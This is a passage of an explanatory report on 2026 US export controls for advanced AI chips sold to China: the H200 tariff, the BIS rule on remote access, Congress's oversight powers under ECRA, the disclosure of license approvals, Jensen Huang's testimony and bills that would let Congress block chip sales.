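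On 14 January 2026, Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to adjust imports that threaten national security. BIS published the new H200 policy the next day. Chips from Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, and the tariff applies when they enter. The tariff exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups and many other domestic uses. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the tariff would apply to any chips for domestic use.

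Supporters can argue that this is an ordinary tariff with its own statutory basis. It might apply to some chips that stay in the country, and Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips for China in the United States. The Supreme Court also observed that Section 232 authorizes duties when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

Critics answer that "in connection with" covers a charge under any statute if its purpose is to make a company pay for an export license. The arrangement supports their view, since BIS's policy requires Taiwanese-made chips to pass through the United States and the tariff's exemptions leave chips bound for China as its main target. The wording of the fee ban weakens their case, because the ban concerns applications and the tariff is due on import. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.

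The arrangement raises two further legal problems. If the tariff is meant to raise money from exports, it may not "adjust" imports as Section 232 requires. It may also violate the Constitution's Export Clause, which prohibits taxes on goods exported from any state. The Supreme Court allows charges that pay for government services to exporters, but a charge based on the value of the goods is less likely to qualify.

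It is uncertain who could sue. Nvidia has little reason to, because the government could refuse its licenses if the company won. Two of its shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, citing the fee ban, but they sought access to its records, not an end to the arrangement.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The earlier chip controls applied mainly to physical sales. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's data center almost anywhere in the world, but a Chinese company could still rent computing power from someone else's data center.

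BIS addressed such rentals in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 570 chips at the ceiling for the H200 policy. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), facilities networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

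The license requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". The requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

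The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule to create a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and control some AI model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and later formally repealed most of it.

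The new rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order on terminology. The phrase does not limit the controls to systems that surpass human intelligence.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release, attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". ECRA does not require BIS staff to draft the rules. It gives the rulemaking powers to the secretary of commerce, who exercises them on the president's behalf and in consultation with other agencies.

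### Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

Under ECRA, exports include shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States and releasing technology to foreign nationals inside the country. An item is a commodity, software or technology. When a company rents a chip remotely, it receives the results of the calculations, but the chip stays where it is.

According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. Wiley concluded that the November rule narrows this position without fully reversing it. BIS still regulates the movement and use of the chip. If a data center in Malaysia begins renting to a Chinese company, BIS can treat the change as an in-country transfer because the chip has a new use or user.

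The text supports this approach better than it supports calling the rental itself an export, but the approach does not cover every case. The act defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. If a Chinese company rents chips in a data center in Virginia, nobody has shipped the chips abroad or transferred them within a foreign country. The word "includes" in the act's definition of export could allow a wider reading, but BIS would have to abandon its 2009 interpretation to adopt one.

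The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill, would amend ECRA to let the government control remote access in addition to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a license for that access, even if the chips had never left the United States or had reached a foreign data center years earlier.

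## What can the committee see, disclose and stop under the act?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee can see the license records that BIS holds, and it can publish confidential ones if the full committee decides that keeping them secret is contrary to the national interest. It cannot stop BIS from granting a license. In November 2026, the committee published records showing that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese companies. Two weeks later, congressional leaders were close to agreeing on a defense bill that would give Congress 30 days to block some chip sales.

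### Access to license records

Section 1761(h) makes most export control records confidential, including license applications, licensing decisions and evidence from investigations, unless the secretary of commerce determines that releasing them is in the national interest. But under the text in the U.S. Code, BIS must give a congressional committee with jurisdiction "any information obtained at any time" under the act, the EAR or the old 1979 statute if the committee's chairman or ranking minority member requests it.

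The minority party can therefore get records without the majority's consent, which a subpoena would normally require. Other members have no such right of their own. The section sets no deadline for BIS to answer and no penalty for refusing. The word "obtained" clearly covers what companies submit and what investigators collect, but it is less clear whether it covers BIS's internal deliberations.

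A member may not publish a confidential record unless the full committee first determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A ranking member can therefore get records but needs votes from the majority to release them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also has access, but its staff may disclose confidential information only to Congress.

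### Advance notice and annual reports

Under Section 1762(c), the president must give the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee advance notice of any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain its intent and rationale. Because BIS can issue most rules without proposing them publicly, the two committees may have a legal right to hear of a rule before anyone else outside the executive branch. But the act does not specify how early the notice must come, and BIS does not need the committees' approval.

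Nvidia may have seen draft export rules before either committee did. In *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, Lotz and Pantazi (2026) reported Senator Andy Kim's account of testimony that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave on 2 December. According to Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, Teter said he had been able to shape Commerce Department export rules before they came out and had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

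The secretary of commerce must also report to Congress by 31 December each year on the preceding fiscal year. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* lists nine subjects for the report, including license processing times, enforcement, the effect of controls on American technological leadership, the work under Section 1758, and a summary of approved applications for "proscribed persons". The report must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

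An annual summary is a slow way to learn about a particular sale. The approvals that the committee published in November 2026 dated from December 2025 to May 2026. They all fell within fiscal year 2026, so the report covering them was not due until the end of December 2026. A summary could also omit the buyers' names and the number of chips.

None of these provisions gives Congress a vote on an individual license. Congress can pass a law forbidding a sale, but the president can veto it, and the chips may have left the country before the law takes effect. ECRA gives Congress a review period for removals from the list of state sponsors of terrorism, but none for sales of advanced technology to China.

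### The McCaul review and Warren's demand

Before the chip sales became a scandal, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who became the committee's chairman in January 2023, led a review of BIS that criticized it as too willing to license exports of sensitive technology to China.

On 23 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used her right as ranking member to demand documents from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS. The request concerned gaps that she believed BIS had opened when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) describes her letter.

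Her main example concerned chip foundries. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs a license unless they carry out certain checks. Warren argued that this presumption worked only alongside a worldwide license requirement, which the AI Diffusion Rule had supplied. Without that requirement, she wrote, foundries could again make chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was still enforcing it.

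Warren's letter also raises the question of how far Section 1761(h) extends. License applications and foundries' reports to BIS are information the bureau obtained from others, but her central question, whether BIS was enforcing a rule, concerns the bureau's own decisions. Section 1761(h) also provides that nothing in it authorizes withholding information from Congress. This helps her case, but it only removes one reason for refusing and does not itself require BIS to hand anything over.

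### The release of 19 November 2026

The full committee decided to release the chip records, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that members voted to do so on the day of the release. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, was chairman at the time. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history but gives no vote count.

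The records cover Nvidia's H200 and a roughly comparable AMD chip, the MI325X. According to an Associated Press story, Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), the two companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies in China or with Chinese headquarters or parents. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent, across 21 applications. Four of the buyers appear on the Defense Department's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military:

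| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of approved chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

These figures cover only approvals, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia acknowledged "limited shipments" to China and reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of the H200 and related chips there. It said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it still had approvals. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead attributed the limited sales to Beijing, which had not authorized the imports.

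Mast also objected to two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Neither responded to questions from CNBC. Mast said it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to them, which left open whether it had. The committee also pointed out that the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application.

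Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration's approach "has put our national security and technology edge at risk" and that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that companies on the Defense Department's list had received over 30 percent of the chips. The table supports that percentage for approvals, not for chips received. The criticism is also weaker for some buyers, because the Defense Department added them to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

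Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, read the same figures as evidence of restraint. BIS had approved about one chip in four, which he did not see as approving everything "willy nilly". That ratio shows that BIS limited the volume, but it is little evidence against Meeks and McGuire's doubts about how carefully BIS examined each buyer.

BIS replied that the records showed its "long track record of transparency with Congress", since it had supplied information on rejections as well as approvals. It said that several agencies took part in its decisions and that the January 2026 policy on the H200 added significant security requirements. Nvidia said its shipments were legal, limited in volume and subject to strict conditions, and that BIS had spent more than half a year on the review. AMD said it complied with American export control law.

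Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions on the older Nvidia chips were needed. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC. He said the new rule on remote access had reduced the other way Chinese companies used American chips.

### Questions for Nvidia and the commerce secretary

Section 1761(h) covers only information that the government already has, so the committee had to question Nvidia to learn what the company knew about its customers. The questions were mainly about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that provides Chinese firms with remote computing power. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China.

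Mast and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath on 1 December. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, put the length of the closed session at more than 11 hours. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists things that Huang said he did not know or could not recall:

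- how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, and for how much;
- whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries;
- what checks Nvidia had made on the company;
- why Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

The committee chose what went on that list and published it the same evening. Three days later the two chairmen released the full transcript and announced it in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

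Huang also testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In prepared remarks previewed in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China. Warren wanted to know "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

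Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, can best answer her. He agreed to testify publicly on 17 December after postponing an earlier hearing. On 3 December the Banking Committee authorized Scott, by voice vote, to subpoena him if he failed to appear. Senators are likely to ask about reports that he delayed action against Megaspeed. Bessent had said publicly that his department and others agreed to place the company on a list of national security concerns, but that the Commerce Department "has the pen". Under ECRA, Congress can demand the records behind such a delay, but no provision lets a committee add a company to the list.

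### Bills to let Congress block chip sales

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress some of the control over licenses that ECRA did not. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his version into the Senate's defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

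*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act, as part of the defense bill, would bar sales of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses to sell other advanced chips. The act would also address Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centers, which BIS's November rule and the separate Remote Access Security Act also cover.

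The statutory ban would be stronger than the 30-day review. BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, but it could change that policy, as it did for the H200. The ban would prevent that while it lasted. Under the review, Congress would have to act to stop a sale. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only through a measure that goes to the president for signature or veto. A president who wanted the sale could therefore veto the measure, and the sale could proceed unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen made the same complaint in 2018 about the review of terrorism listings. The H200 sales that the committee disclosed in November would probably fall under the review, not the ban, but members would still learn of a license in time to object.

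Congressional leaders also agreed to attach two related bills. According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to order either location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips that have gone abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the servicing provision so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing a complete ban.

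Supporters see the Nvidia affair as proof that Congress should no longer leave these decisions to the executive. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes China can exploit. The November records strengthen the argument for earlier notice, because the public learned of the approvals at least six months after BIS granted them.

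Opponents doubt that tighter limits would serve American interests. Huang has said that shutting Nvidia out of China would surrender the market to Chinese products that can now do much of the same work, according to a New York Times report summarized in Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). He has also dismissed concerns about Chinese military use of the chips as overblown. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) calls for the defense bill to pass without provisions that he believes would harm the American chip industry. The Chinese government also objects. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its reaction in July to the three measures.

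In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia successfully lobbied Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to remove or soften the new provisions.

The chip bills had better prospects by December. By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December Scott agreed to include the three chip bills in the final package. This was his first public support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval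 the negotiators needed, and expected them to release the package within days. Talking Points Memo had reported in late November that tighter controls might attract a veto-proof majority.
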